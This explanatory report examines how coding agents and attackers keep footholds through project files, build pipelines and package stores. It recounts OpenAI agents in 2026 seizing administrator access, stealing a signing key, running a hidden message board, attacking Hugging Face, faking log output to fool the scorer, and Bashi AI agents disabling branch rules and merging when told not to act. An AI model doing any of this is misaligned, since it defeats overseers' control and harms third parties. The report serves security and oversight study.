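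Nobody knows how the file reached the customer's computer. Forever demonstrated that a web page can save a file with a chosen name to the Downloads folder without a click, but did not establish that an attacker had done this to the customer. David recounts that the news site BleepingComputer tried the demonstration page and received a harmless AGENTS.md. Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved it without asking but showed a notification, while Brave asked for approval. The success rates, and the claim that about half of Forever's customers run coding agents in Downloads, come only from Forever, and KIberblick points out that Forever's report is also advertising.

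### Trust prompts and the places a reviewer has to look

Vendors mainly guard against dangerous project files by having the harness ask developers whether they trust an unfamiliar folder when they open it. The harness should not run the project's code until the developer says yes, but early versions of Claude Code sometimes failed to wait. In *Caught in the Hook*, a report for the security company Check Point, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) describe three flaws they found in 2025.

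The earliest issue was that Claude Code's dialog didn't make clear what users were agreeing to. It mentioned running files with the user's permission, but once the user accepted, the project's hooks ran without another prompt. Anthropic introduced a clearer warning in August 2025.

Check Point then found that a project's settings could approve the project's own tool servers. Claude Code started them while the trust dialog was still waiting for an answer. This flaw is CVE-2025-59536, its number in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. MITRE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025), the catalogue entry, rates its severity at 8.7 out of 10 and lists version 1.0.111 as the first safe one. Check Point reported the flaw on 3 September, and by 22 September Anthropic had changed Claude Code so that tool servers could not start before the user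 approved them. (*Towards Secure Agent Skills* gives this number to the hooks problem, which in fact had a separate advisory.)

The last flaw let a project's settings send the user's Anthropic key to another server before the user had answered the dialog. Anthropic fixed this in December 2025 by delaying all such requests until the user had agreed.

These repairs ensure that the user is asked first, but they do not limit what a project can do once the user says yes. Both routes in Datadog Security Labs' experiment work after that approval. Codex adds a further check for hooks by recording a fingerprint of each hook's exact definition and skipping a new or changed hook until the user has reviewed it. But the fingerprint does not cover the contents of a script that the hook starts, and the experiment's tool-server route avoided the hook review altogether.

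Datadog objects more broadly that code can hide in too many places. Besides hooks and tool servers, it lists skills, editor tasks, container settings, start-up files for programming languages and ordinary programs in the repository. An attacker needs only one of them, while "a reviewer has to find them all". Datadog published a search for the common settings but warned that an empty result does not prove a project safe. It sells a product for monitoring coding agents, so it has a reason to stress the weakness of manual review. However, Donenfeld and Vanunu similarly observe that in ordinary code review, developers tend to treat configuration as background information and give it less attention than the program itself.

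Some instructions never trigger a prompt. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, built an attack that requires the user only to ask an agent to check the security of someone else's code. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the instruction was in the README, the introductory text file that nearly every repository has. The agent read the file, treated the script it suggested as part of the job and ran the script. Anthropic had issued three patches against malicious configuration files in the previous six months, but none of them covered READMEs.

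Trust prompts still offer some protection. Declining one keeps the project's automatic code from running, and a developer who accepts can do so in a disposable environment without valuable credentials, as Datadog recommends. The protection is weaker against a misaligned agent, which works in a folder that its operators have already trusted. A one-time prompt cannot cover the agent's later edits to hooks or instruction files, which arrive together with the changes the operators asked for.

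Codex's rule for changed hooks suits this situation better because Codex prompts the user again when a hook changes, but the rule covers only hooks. Operators could also prevent the agent from writing to its own settings and instruction files, or compare those files with a trusted copy after each session. Blocking writes would be inconvenient for teams that rely on their agents to keep the instructions up to date.

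## Build pipelines, dependencies and package stores

Unlike a hook or an instruction file, which takes effect when somebody works in the project, a change to the build takes effect without anyone opening the project, because build servers fetch the code and run it automatically. The finished software then goes to machines whose owners may never look at the repository. An agent that altered the build could therefore leave a foothold on computers it could never log in to.

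### One change from commit to deployment

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix how an application displays dates. The agent decides to use a small date library and adds it to the project's list of dependencies, the packages of other people's code that the project needs. The package manager then updates the lockfile, which records the exact version of every package in use, including those the library needs. Some packages contain an install script, a program that runs automatically during installation. The harness could stop the change at this point by asking the developer before installing anything.

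The agent commits its work to a new branch, sends the branch to the server and opens a pull request, which proposes merging the branch into the main version. CI normally tests the branch straight away so that reviewers can see the results. On GitHub, the instructions for these tests are in workflow files, which sit in the repository with the rest of the code. A computer called a runner downloads the branch, installs the dependencies, often from a shared cache, and runs the tests. By the time a reviewer looks at the pull request, the agent's change has usually run on a second machine. To prevent this, a rule has to apply before the tests start, for example by limiting who can trigger a workflow.

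The merge is the main checkpoint. A person can read the change and reject it, and a rule can block the merge until somebody has approved it and the tests have passed. After the merge, a release workflow builds the application and stores the result as a package or container image. This workflow usually has publishing credentials that the tests lack. Servers then fetch the new image or, if the project is a library, other people's projects download the new version. Some teams require a person to approve each release. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a London start-up, Bashi AI, where code goes live automatically once it reaches the production branch.

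A harmful change could take the same route as the date library. The table assumes an agent that uses the developer's own login. Its entries on access are inferences from how these systems usually work.

| Point in the pipeline | Write access needed | Does the agent normally have it? | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| CI workflow file | Permission to push to the repository; some GitHub tokens need an extra permission for these files | Often | A commit, and a log of each run |
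| Dependency list and lockfile | Permission to push to the repository | Yes; updating them is routine work | A commit, though lockfile changes can be very long |
| Install script | Publishing rights over the package that contains it | Only for the team's own packages, if it can reach a publishing credential; but it often chooses which packages to install | A package version in the store |
| Shared cache | A CI job with permission to save to it | Indirectly, since CI runs the agent's code | The log of the job that saved it; nothing in the repository |
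| Long-lived runner | A CI job on that runner, or a login to it | Indirectly, for the same reason | Job logs and changed files on the runner; nothing in the repository |
| Published package or image | A publishing credential, or a merge that starts a release | Through a merge, unless a rule requires somebody else's approval | A new version, with the publishing account and the time |

Many organisations run their own build runners and use the same machine for months. A file that one job leaves on the disk is still there for the next job, which may belong to another project and have more valuable credentials. These runners are ordinary computers, so the scheduled jobs and services described earlier also work on them.

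### The npm worms

Since September 2025, attackers have used dependencies and build pipelines to spread a series of worms, programs that copy themselves from one system to another. They have mainly targeted npm, the public store from which most JavaScript projects get their packages. A worm usually starts running when someone installs an infected package. It steals the credentials it finds on the machine and uses any that allow publishing to release infected versions of the victim's own packages.

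The counts below come from CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025), Unit 42 (the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks), and StepSecurity (2026), which sells protection for build pipelines.

| Wave | Reported scale | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | Over 500 packages | CISA |
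| Shai-Hulud 2.0, November 2025 | 796 packages | Datadog Security Labs |
| Mini Shai-Hulud, 11 May 2026 | 373 versions of 169 packages by the end of the day | Unit 42 |
| Mini Shai-Hulud, 19 May 2026 | 639 versions of 323 packages in about an hour | Unit 42 |
| Miasma, 1 June 2026 | At least 32 Red Hat packages | Unit 42 |
| ChainDrop, 4 August 2026 | 444 packages and 2,212 versions in under four hours | StepSecurity |

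The totals depend on when and how each organisation counted. Two days after ChainDrop began, CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) reported over 1,300 affected versions. It also put the affected packages at two billion downloads a month, but that figure measures their popularity and is a poor guide to how many machines the worm infected. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that a payload already known to researchers appeared in four new npm releases in September 2026, after a gap of 111 days.

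People launched these worms. CISA attributes the original to a "malicious cyber actor", and Unit 42 attributes both May waves to a group called TeamPCP. The group also claimed authorship, according to the internet company Akamai. The worm's source code became public on 12 May, so it is less certain which people were behind the later attacks. Once running, the worms followed fixed code to find new victims without further help. In some of the spring attacks, people labelled their commits as the work of Claude, so an agent's name on a commit is weak evidence that an agent wrote it.

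### What the worms left behind

An infected package is a foothold, because any project that lists it may install the worm again at the next build. The worms also left footholds in repositories and CI. Cybersecurity Help's *Second wave of Sha1-Hulud npm attacks hits hundreds of packages* reports that in November 2025 the worm registered victims' computers as GitHub runners, which let the attackers run commands on them later. ChainDrop planted start-up files for editors and agents, much as Miasma had. Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026) found that the worm could write these files to as many as 50 branches of a repository.

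The attack of 11 May began with TanStack, a popular family of web-development libraries. An outsider opened a pull request that caused TanStack's CI to run the outsider's code, which saved altered files in a cache shared with the release workflow. Unit 42 reports that the files then lay dormant for eight hours. When a maintainer made an ordinary change to the main branch, the release workflow started and loaded them. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attack resulted in 84 malicious versions in six minutes.

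The attacker was an outsider with no publishing rights and no permission to change TanStack's code, and needed only to have a proposed change tested. Most coding agents have at least that much access to the projects they work on. The foothold was in the cache, where a reviewer reading the project's files would not have seen it.

### Removing them

For the first wave, CISA told organisations to search their lockfiles for affected packages, including indirect dependencies, and to check artifact repositories for stored copies. An internal repository can keep supplying an infected version after npm has deleted it. CISA also advised pinning dependencies to versions released before 16 September 2025 and replacing all developer credentials immediately. CSA Singapore later advised rebuilding every system that had installed a ChainDrop package. During the May attacks, the security company Arctic Wolf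 pointed out that choosing a safe version does not clean a machine on which the worm has already run. Some of what the worm leaves behind may be outside the dependency folders.

By 2026, replacing credentials immediately had become risky. According to Unit 42, the worm of 11 May installed a background program that kept checking whether a stolen GitHub token still worked and deleted the user's files if it did not. Marinho (2026) gave a similar warning about ChainDrop in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*. Responders have to disable the program before they cancel the token, so the stolen token stays valid a little longer.

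A complete eviction can take a lot of work. *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), from the monitoring software company Grafana Labs, describes how the worm ran on the company's runners on 11 May and leaked credentials. The company replaced the ones it knew about but missed one. Three days later an intruder used that credential to make a commit through one of Grafana's automation accounts and began copying the company's repositories. A ransom demand followed.

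Within about four hours of confirming the intrusion on 16 May, Grafana suspended every application connected to its GitHub account. It reverted the intruder's changes and finished replacing credentials the next day, then froze all non-critical code changes. Staff scanned 1,200 repositories and audited 280 applications. On 26 May, Grafana began lifting the freeze one repository at a time, after each had passed a full review and switched to short-lived credentials. The security firm Mandiant found no evidence of tampering in the code that Grafana delivers to users. Rebuilding the runners on the first day would not have prevented the intrusion, because the missed credential worked from anywhere.

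### Lasting longer but easier to see

A foothold in the build survives the replacement of any one machine because new machines get their software from the same repository and package stores. A replacement runner reads the same workflow file, and a reinstalled laptop downloads the same dependency. An artifact repository can preserve a foothold in the same way within a single company, and OpenAI's agents used such a repository in the incident of July 2026.

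The usual reply is that such a foothold is much easier to find, because version control records who changed what and when, colleagues review changes before and after a merge, and security companies scan new public packages. ChainDrop supports part of this reply. Datadog Security Labs reconstructed the timeline of the attack on keyv, the first package affected, almost to the second. Less than six minutes after the earliest malicious commit it recovered, a comment from the maintainer's account warned of unexpected code and told people not to merge or publish. The infected version still reached npm about 27 minutes after the warning. The attacker had pushed the change straight to the main branch, so nobody had to approve it.

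The history is also less permanent than the reply implies. Somebody later deleted one of the malicious commits from GitHub, and part of Datadog's reconstruction relies on an independent public archive of GitHub activity. A private repository has no such archive unless its owner keeps one.

A worm in hundreds of public packages attracts attention within hours, but far fewer people read the build settings in a private repository, so whether anyone notices one altered setting there depends mostly on review.

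### How carefully people review agents' changes

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in fairly popular public repositories, using a dataset released in 2025. About 61% had no recorded review, and another 23% were reviewed only by other agents. People visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

In repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people, the same researchers found that human participation was almost the same, at 30.1% for agents' changes and 30.8% for people's. Light review therefore seems to be normal in many projects rather than specific to agents' changes. The numbers probably understate human review, since a maintainer can read a change and merge it without commenting. However, about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an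 agent, compared with under 2% on people's.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that a second person routinely reviews changes written by people, whereas the person who started an agent is most often the only one who reviews its changes. The study notes that this can count as independent review if the agent is considered the author. That seems right when the concern is a misaligned agent, because the agent and the person who started it may have different goals. But the person has to read the change, including the long lockfile and the workflow settings, and not just check that the dates now display correctly.

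The pull request record may not show that an agent was involved. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), Claude Code and Codex open pull requests under the developer's account, as Cursor usually does, while Copilot, Devin and Google Jules use their own bot accounts.

When an agent uses a person's account, its approval can satisfy a rule that requires review from a second account. Manji reports this from Bashi AI, a company with three engineers, where Manji is the technical lead and ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel through a personal GitHub account. From 3 October 2026, every change to the main branch needed passing tests and approval from an account other than the author's. All 263 merges up to the middle of the month met the rule, excluding those by an automatic updating tool. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's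 account. Some of these approvals relayed a decision by Manji and others did not, but nobody recorded which.

Agents had also changed the rule itself. In late September and on 1 October, agent sessions repeatedly switched off its enforcement, merged a change and switched it back on, mostly under a recorded emergency procedure. In August, an agent told to research a question and take no action merged two pull requests. Manji responded to such problems with written rules for later sessions to read, but only three of 45 such rules were fully enforced by a technical mechanism.

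The proportions may not hold elsewhere, because they come from one small company whose lead both designed and studied the process. Manji does not suggest that any agent was trying to preserve its access, but the case shows that an agent with an administrator's login can approve changes and suspend the approval rule, and that the platform will attribute both actions to a person.

Reviewers also have to catch flaws in the application's own code, which an agent could use to regain access without leaving a visible foothold. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave recent agents identical tasks in real C and C++ projects and varied only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. The share of secure solutions was about 35 percentage points lower when the existing code was insecure. When asked to check their flawed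 code, the agents identified the flaw about 70% of the time. A reviewer who finds such a flaw cannot tell from the code alone whether the agent planted it or copied it from existing code.

### What the main controls block

Branch protection is a set of rules that the server enforces on chosen branches, such as requiring an approval and a successful test before a merge. It blocks direct pushes like the one that started ChainDrop, provided the account making the push cannot lift the rules. It does not cover other branches. At Bashi AI, an agent merged seven pull requests into unprotected working branches in 58 seconds, six of them before their tests had started. The combined change then had to enter the protected main branch, where the server required a new approval and a new test run, and the protection worked as the team had intended.

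A required reviewer is a named person or group whose approval the server requires. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from a list of people, so that agents can still comment but cannot approve one another's work. The server should also cancel an approval if the change is edited afterwards. At Bashi AI, the server cancelled approvals on about a quarter of pull requests once the team was working under the rule. These controls don't ensure that reviewers read carefully. One Bashi AI engineer reported reading a good part of each change and relying on review agents for the rest.

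Short-lived runners start from a fresh system for each job and disappear when it ends, along with any files or background programs the job left behind. They do not help when a job copies a credential while it is running, or when the foothold is in a workflow file that every new runner runs. A shared cache is also stored outside the runner, so the TanStack attack could have succeeded on runners that lasted only minutes. GitHub closed that route in June 2026 by stopping less trusted workflows from changing the caches that others use.

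Pinning a dependency means fixing it at an exact version, so that a build does not pick up a new release automatically. Pinned projects would not have installed the malicious releases in the attack of 19 May. The attackers chose version numbers higher than the latest genuine ones, so projects that accepted any recent version would have installed them at the next opportunity. Delaying updates gives similar protection, and GitHub's automatic updating tool now waits three days before it proposes a new version, except for security fixes. Pinning protects a project from outsiders who tamper with its suppliers. But coding agents often edit the file that contains the pins, so pinning offers little protection from an agent that can change them, unless a reviewer checks the lockfile.

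Install scripts have become harder to abuse. npm 12, released in July 2026, skips them unless the project has approved them. Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, writes that almost every npm worm since late 2025 had run at install time, but that the change does not stop attackers from publishing through a maintainer's account. Six days after the release, Microsoft (2026) identified an attack on the AsyncAPI packages that needed no install script, because the malicious code ran when a program loaded the package.

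In May 2026, npm introduced staged publishing, which holds a new version of a package in a queue until a maintainer approves it with a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. An attacker with a stolen pipeline credential can then add versions to the queue but cannot release them. Projects have to opt in, and the check restrains a coding agent only if the agent cannot access the second proof.

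## How OpenAI's agents regained access after a rebuild in July 2026

In the attacks on developers described so far, people set up the persistent access. In June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gave themselves lasting control of a shared artifact repository without being told to. OpenAI shut the repository down and rebuilt it. Within two days, agents were again using it to reach the internet. Thirteen days after the rebuild, a different model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind.

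The agents in the incident were taking ExploitGym, a security test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of secret text, called a flag, as proof. The agents worked in separate containers without direct internet access. They got software packages from Artifactory, JFrog's artifact repository, which OpenAI hosted itself. Artifactory downloaded packages from outside, kept copies and supplied them to the agents. Many of the agents shared one login, so supposedly isolated agents could affect one another through Artifactory. It was also one of the few services they could reach that was connected to the internet.

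Two reports published on 26 August 2026 give the fullest account. One is OpenAI's technical report, and the other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, for which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises examining the agents' messages and reasoning. Two of them work for METR and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The table lists the main events, with times here and below in UTC. "Survival", as opposed to re-entry, means that something left behind kept working or influencing later agents.

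| Date in 2026 | Event | Survival or re-entry |
|---|---|---|
| From spring | Agents left files and then notes in Artifactory | Survival: the notes outlasted the sessions that wrote them |
| 26 June to 4 July | Agents created administrator accounts and installed plug-ins | Survival: both outlasted single sessions |
| 5 to 6 July | OpenAI shut Artifactory down and started a fresh copy | Clean-up |
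| 8 July | Agents reached the internet and started a new message board | Re-entry |
| From 9 July | An agent put a substituted container image in the cache | A foothold that apparently never ran |
| 13 July | Agents stole the key that Artifactory uses to sign login tokens | Re-entry, at administrator level |
| 19 July | A different model found that key material and used it | Survival between runs, with no clean-up in between |
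| From 19 July | OpenAI stopped the tests, rebuilt the systems and locked the model away | Clean-up |

### Notes, accounts and plug-ins

According to OpenAI, an agent first wrote a file to Artifactory on 20 April. On 8 May, an agent in training needed files from the internet to complete a spreadsheet but could not reach them. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them, failed, and happened to leave a file there. Four days later, another agent lacked a database file it needed for its task, so it left a note in Artifactory asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own. The shared login already let them write files, so they did not have to break into anything.

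The notes were a form of persistence because they preserved information that agents in other runs could read later. By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by using information from the notes. An internal team at OpenAI noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access at about that time, but the agents kept their access to Artifactory.

OpenAI presented part of this history at the Black Hat security conference in August. Willison (2026) drew a timeline from that talk in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. According to the timeline, OpenAI started training a new experimental model on 11 June, and this model could read the messages its predecessors had left. OpenAI calls the model "highly persistent", meaning that it keeps working at hard problems for a long time. This differs from persistence in the security sense, though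 the model was involved in both.

On the evening of 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym found a previously unknown flaw that turned the shared login into administrator access. Within 25 minutes they had used it to create two administrator accounts. They then installed plug-ins (scripts that add functions to Artifactory) and by 29 June were using them to run commands on the server. OpenAI describes the result as "persistent application-level control".

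These footholds were much like the ones human intruders leave, and discarding an agent's own container would not have removed either of them. OpenAI's report does not explain why an agent made an account when it already held an administrator token. The agent may have done so to keep access for longer, since tokens tend to expire, or the account may have been more convenient.

The next day, 27 June, a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, a systematic search for network services that accept connections. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop, and it continued for another week, until the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory late on 4 July.

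On 5 July, while dealing with that outage, staff found the footholds: an unauthorised account, unapproved repositories, the plug-ins and several changed settings. Comparing the server with a trusted record of its configuration would have revealed all of these, but the reports do not mention any such comparison before the failure.

### What the first rebuild removed

OpenAI took the compromised server offline on 5 July, kept its storage for the investigation and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt Artifactory was running early the next morning. New workloads no longer received the shared login. OpenAI also blocked the part of Artifactory that contained the flaw, restricted the kinds of request agents could make and reported the flaw to JFrog.

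The rebuild seems to have destroyed any footholds on the old server. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI attested that the new copy started with an empty cache, which erased every message on the old board. Neither report describes an account, plug-in or note from the old server turning up on the new one. Agents tried and failed to gain administrator rights on 9 July, which suggests that no usable administrator account had carried over either.

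The rebuild left the conditions behind the intrusion largely unchanged. The agents still needed packages, so Artifactory remained connected to both their containers and the outside world. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand the significance of agents communicating. Security tests resumed on 7 July and included many tasks that the agents could not solve honestly.

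The new restrictions held at first, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through Artifactory failed on 6 July. But at 00:06 on 8 July, an agent opened a public bug-tracking site.

### New routes on 8 July

By that afternoon, agents were also leaving messages again. They had previously written notes in files, but now they created folders in Artifactory's cache and put the messages in the folder names. Willison notes that this method did not require a login, so withdrawing the shared login had not stopped it.

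The new board's origin is good evidence of re-entry. Wijk and colleagues traced the main board to a single agent that did not know of any earlier one. It had noticed that it could create folders and tested what else this allowed. About seven hours later, after concluding that its task was impossible, it realised that it could use folder names to send messages to the other agents whose activity it could see in the cache. At about 23:00 it posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had written 1,188 messages on the board.

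The agents could regain access without any program or account surviving the rebuild. Even a perfect search of the new server on 7 July would have found nothing, because the agents had not yet arrived. However, OpenAI says that the agents behind the new method had been trained while the old board and its internet access existed, so the model may have learned habits that replacing the server would not remove.

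Over the next five days, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in these tests used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### What the board kept alive

The agents' containers sometimes reset, which returned an agent to an earlier state and erased its recent work, but anything it had posted on the new board was still there. Wijk and colleagues found that agents seemed to be saving occasional copies of their notes on the board for this reason, and one agent built a system that logged the resets automatically.

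Agents also passed work to one another. The agent that had started the board had little of its computing budget left when a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself. The older agent sent the newcomer a file of findings, and the newcomer then became a coordinator and gave out hundreds of assignments. After 13 July, a later group of agents found the board and adopted a method of signing messages that the earlier group had invented.

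Some agents also left code. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it cannot see how the automatic scorer marks that answer. On 9 July agents began leaving small scripts in their containers that would start when something read the flag and then report to the board. The early scripts often started by accident, but a few reported on the real scorer. On 11 July one script revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

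Such a script is a modest foothold with a clear trigger. It ran after the agent had finished, and the information went to other agents. The script probably disappeared with the container soon afterwards.

### The substituted container image

The agents' most ambitious foothold was in Artifactory's store of container images. From 9 July, an agent exploited another unknown flaw to make Artifactory fetch an image from an outside account and save it under the name of a trusted image from CyberGym, a security test closely related to ExploitGym. Anyone who requested the trusted image by name could then have received the agent's version.

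The substituted image would have taken effect when a container that used it was created or restarted. The agent's target was the container it was supposed to break into, where it could then run commands and complete its task. OpenAI confirmed that the substitution in the cache had succeeded but found no evidence that any other workload downloaded or ran the image.

Replacing containers does not remove this kind of foothold, because each new container made from the altered image reinstalls it until someone corrects the cache.

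Wijk and colleagues describe what appears to be the same project from the agents' side. Agents made altered copies of the programs they had to attack, put them in the cache, and looked for a way to force a restart. They persuaded other agents that had little budget left to disable their own targets. Doing so would almost certainly make those agents fail their tasks if no altered copy appeared. The reviewers had not seen any of these attempts succeed by 13 July.

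Once, an altered image disappeared from the cache, and the agent in charge of it did not respond. Another agent on its team, which had kept a copy, posted a countdown on the board to give others time to object, and restored the image when nobody did. If defenders had deleted the image at that point without stopping the agents, the agents might have restored it in the same way.

### Hugging Face and the stolen signing key

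On 10 July an agent came across valid Hugging Face credentials that somebody had left publicly accessible online, and it shared them with the other agents through the board. The next day agents used flaws in the way Hugging Face processed datasets to run their own code on its servers. OpenAI counts 41 affected production servers and says the agents downloaded four private code repositories. One agent installed a small program that checked a public dataset every five seconds for new commands, so agents could keep control of a server without repeating the original attack.

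Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company closed the flaws, removed the intruder's foothold, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. The intrusion had lasted less than three days. The agents noticed when their access ended on 13 July. Some found that their stolen credentials had stopped working, and one reported to the board that it could no longer use its route.

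No report describes the agents getting back into Hugging Face. This is only limited evidence that the clean-up worked, because a large share of the agents had already stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, including the eleven that Wijk and colleagues ranked as the attack's main coordinators. The reviewers think an outside process ended those runs but do not know what it was.

Agents resumed attacking OpenAI's Artifactory on the same day that Hugging Face shut them out. They used another previously unknown flaw to run code on it and steal its signing key. Artifactory uses this key to mark login tokens as genuine, so anyone who has it can make a token with administrator rights. The agents made one, and Artifactory accepted it.

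The agents had regained the access that the rebuild took away, through a flaw unrelated to the June one. Fixing the June flaw had been necessary, but Artifactory contained others, and the agents kept looking for them. JFrog confirmed that it has since fixed the flaw that let agents reach the internet (Fortune, 2026).

### The return on 19 July

Six days later, OpenAI was running a separate test of a different internal model. OpenAI says the model belonged to the same family as Astra, the company's next model, but had gone through different later training. The model's agents found the encrypted signing key, the material needed to decrypt it and code for making tokens, all of which earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory's cache that anyone could read without logging in. The new agents decrypted the key, made a new administrator token and regained control of Artifactory.

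OpenAI comments that the agents "did not need to maintain a persistent implant in the target". That is correct if an implant means a program that hides on a server and waits for instructions. But the agents did depend on stored key material that others had left behind. By the definition used here, that material was a foothold, much as an added login key is one even though it is not a program.

The agents stole the key a week after the rebuild, and nobody cleaned up between the theft and the key's reuse, so calling this a return after the rebuild could be misleading. The key remained usable after the sessions that stole it had ended, and it helped a model that had taken no part in the theft. Nothing in the case shows that the agents' access could have survived a competent clean-up. Replacing the signing key would have made the stolen copies worthless, but emptying the cache would not have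 been enough, because the agents had also sent a copy to a site outside OpenAI.

It is also unclear how far the agents planned this. The earlier agents habitually shared tools and credentials with one another, so they may have stored the material for others to use, though they had no apparent reason to expect this particular model. One agent leaving something useful where a later one will look is enough for this kind of persistence.

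Some agents went much further into OpenAI's systems that day, using a publicly known Linux flaw to take full control of the machine beneath their container. Agents then gained administrator rights over a cluster, a group of machines that run containers together, and read 956 stored secrets. The secrets included Artifactory's master keys and credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. Each of these secrets could have let agents back in until OpenAI replaced it.

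A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, an agent had created another administrator account.

OpenAI did not yet know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It had contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data. The connection became clear on 20 July, when OpenAI's staff reported stolen credentials they had found and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack.

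### The second clean-up

In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and ended six groups of containers that agents had started. The timeline in OpenAI's report gives a creation date for only one administrator account made after the rebuild, so outsiders cannot tell when most of the 22 were created or what they were for.

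OpenAI reimaged the worker machines it knew agents had compromised and removed the footholds it knew about. It then started a full rebuild of the cluster, its management system, the database and the storage. The rebuild mattered because the earlier measures covered only what investigators had found, and an agent with control of the whole cluster could have changed other machines too.

OpenAI also fixed the ways agents had gained control of Artifactory and the cluster, blocked ExploitGym from running, and initially denied all outbound network access to the agents' containers. It removed Artifactory, which the July rebuild had kept in service, from that environment. Agents had also used a password they found online to store files in a stranger's account on a service outside OpenAI's network. OpenAI preserved those files and then began removing them from the account.

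By 23 July, OpenAI had reported that all work with the experimental model's family was shut down, and it had locked the weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it. Staff moved the saved versions to restricted storage, deleted the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. On 29 July, six days after the reported shutdown, they found and shut down one more version that was still in light use.

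The first clean-up replaced one server, but similar agents returned to it the next day. The second clean-up removed the server and also stopped the agents. OpenAI's report, published five weeks later, does not describe the agents returning again.

### How unusual the conditions were

To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that apply to its customers' agents. In later experiments, it found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the software and standing instructions of its public products. It also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs it tested. These results are preliminary, come from the company whose products they concern, and are based on replaying a known incident. Still, they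 make the incident a poor guide to how often an ordinary coding agent would behave this way.

The tasks also pushed the agents towards cheating. The 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and these make up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. But the first notes in May came from much more ordinary work, when an agent that needed a missing file asked others for it. Broken links and missing files are common in real projects, though few developers give an agent days of computing time to look for a way around them.

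The agents appear to have been trying to get a passing score. According to Wijk and colleagues, they worked out within hours how to calculate any task's flag. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent most of their effort looking for a way to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In an automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer. Several agents knowingly ended their own runs to gather information for the others, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to stay running.

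The agents were still misaligned by the definition used here. Their instructions told them to use only the specified flaw, and many acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The reviewers found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one. Lasting access was useful for getting a score, but the same accounts and plug-ins would also have worked for an agent with a worse purpose.

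The session records are imperfect evidence because agents developed ways to make them show false output, in the hope of deceiving the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found false output in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records OpenAI had given them, though all the cases they noticed were small, obvious tests. OpenAI, by contrast, writes that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Investigators can rely on a session record only if the agent had no way to interfere with the software that produces it.

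The outside review also covered the period unevenly. OpenAI limited the review to 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material was from 7 July onwards. The reviewers saw only one session record from before the rebuild. They could study the new message board in detail, but their remit excluded the events of 19 July, OpenAI's investigation and its repairs. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search records too long for people to read, and they say it made mistakes.

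Substantial independent evidence therefore supports the account of the re-entry on 8 July. The public evidence for the administrator accounts in June, the reuse of the key on 19 July and the success of the final clean-up comes mainly from OpenAI. Forlini (2026) adds in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents, and that its report contains none of the code or system evidence that Hugging Face included in its own.

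## Whether agents try to persist without being told to

The July incident took place under unusual conditions. Other evidence of what agents do unprompted comes from an outside assessment of four AI companies, incidents the companies disclosed, and simulations and records of ordinary programming work. In several of these settings, agents left something behind for later agents or for themselves. However, almost none of the research counted such cases, and they have several plausible explanations.

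### METR's assessment of four companies

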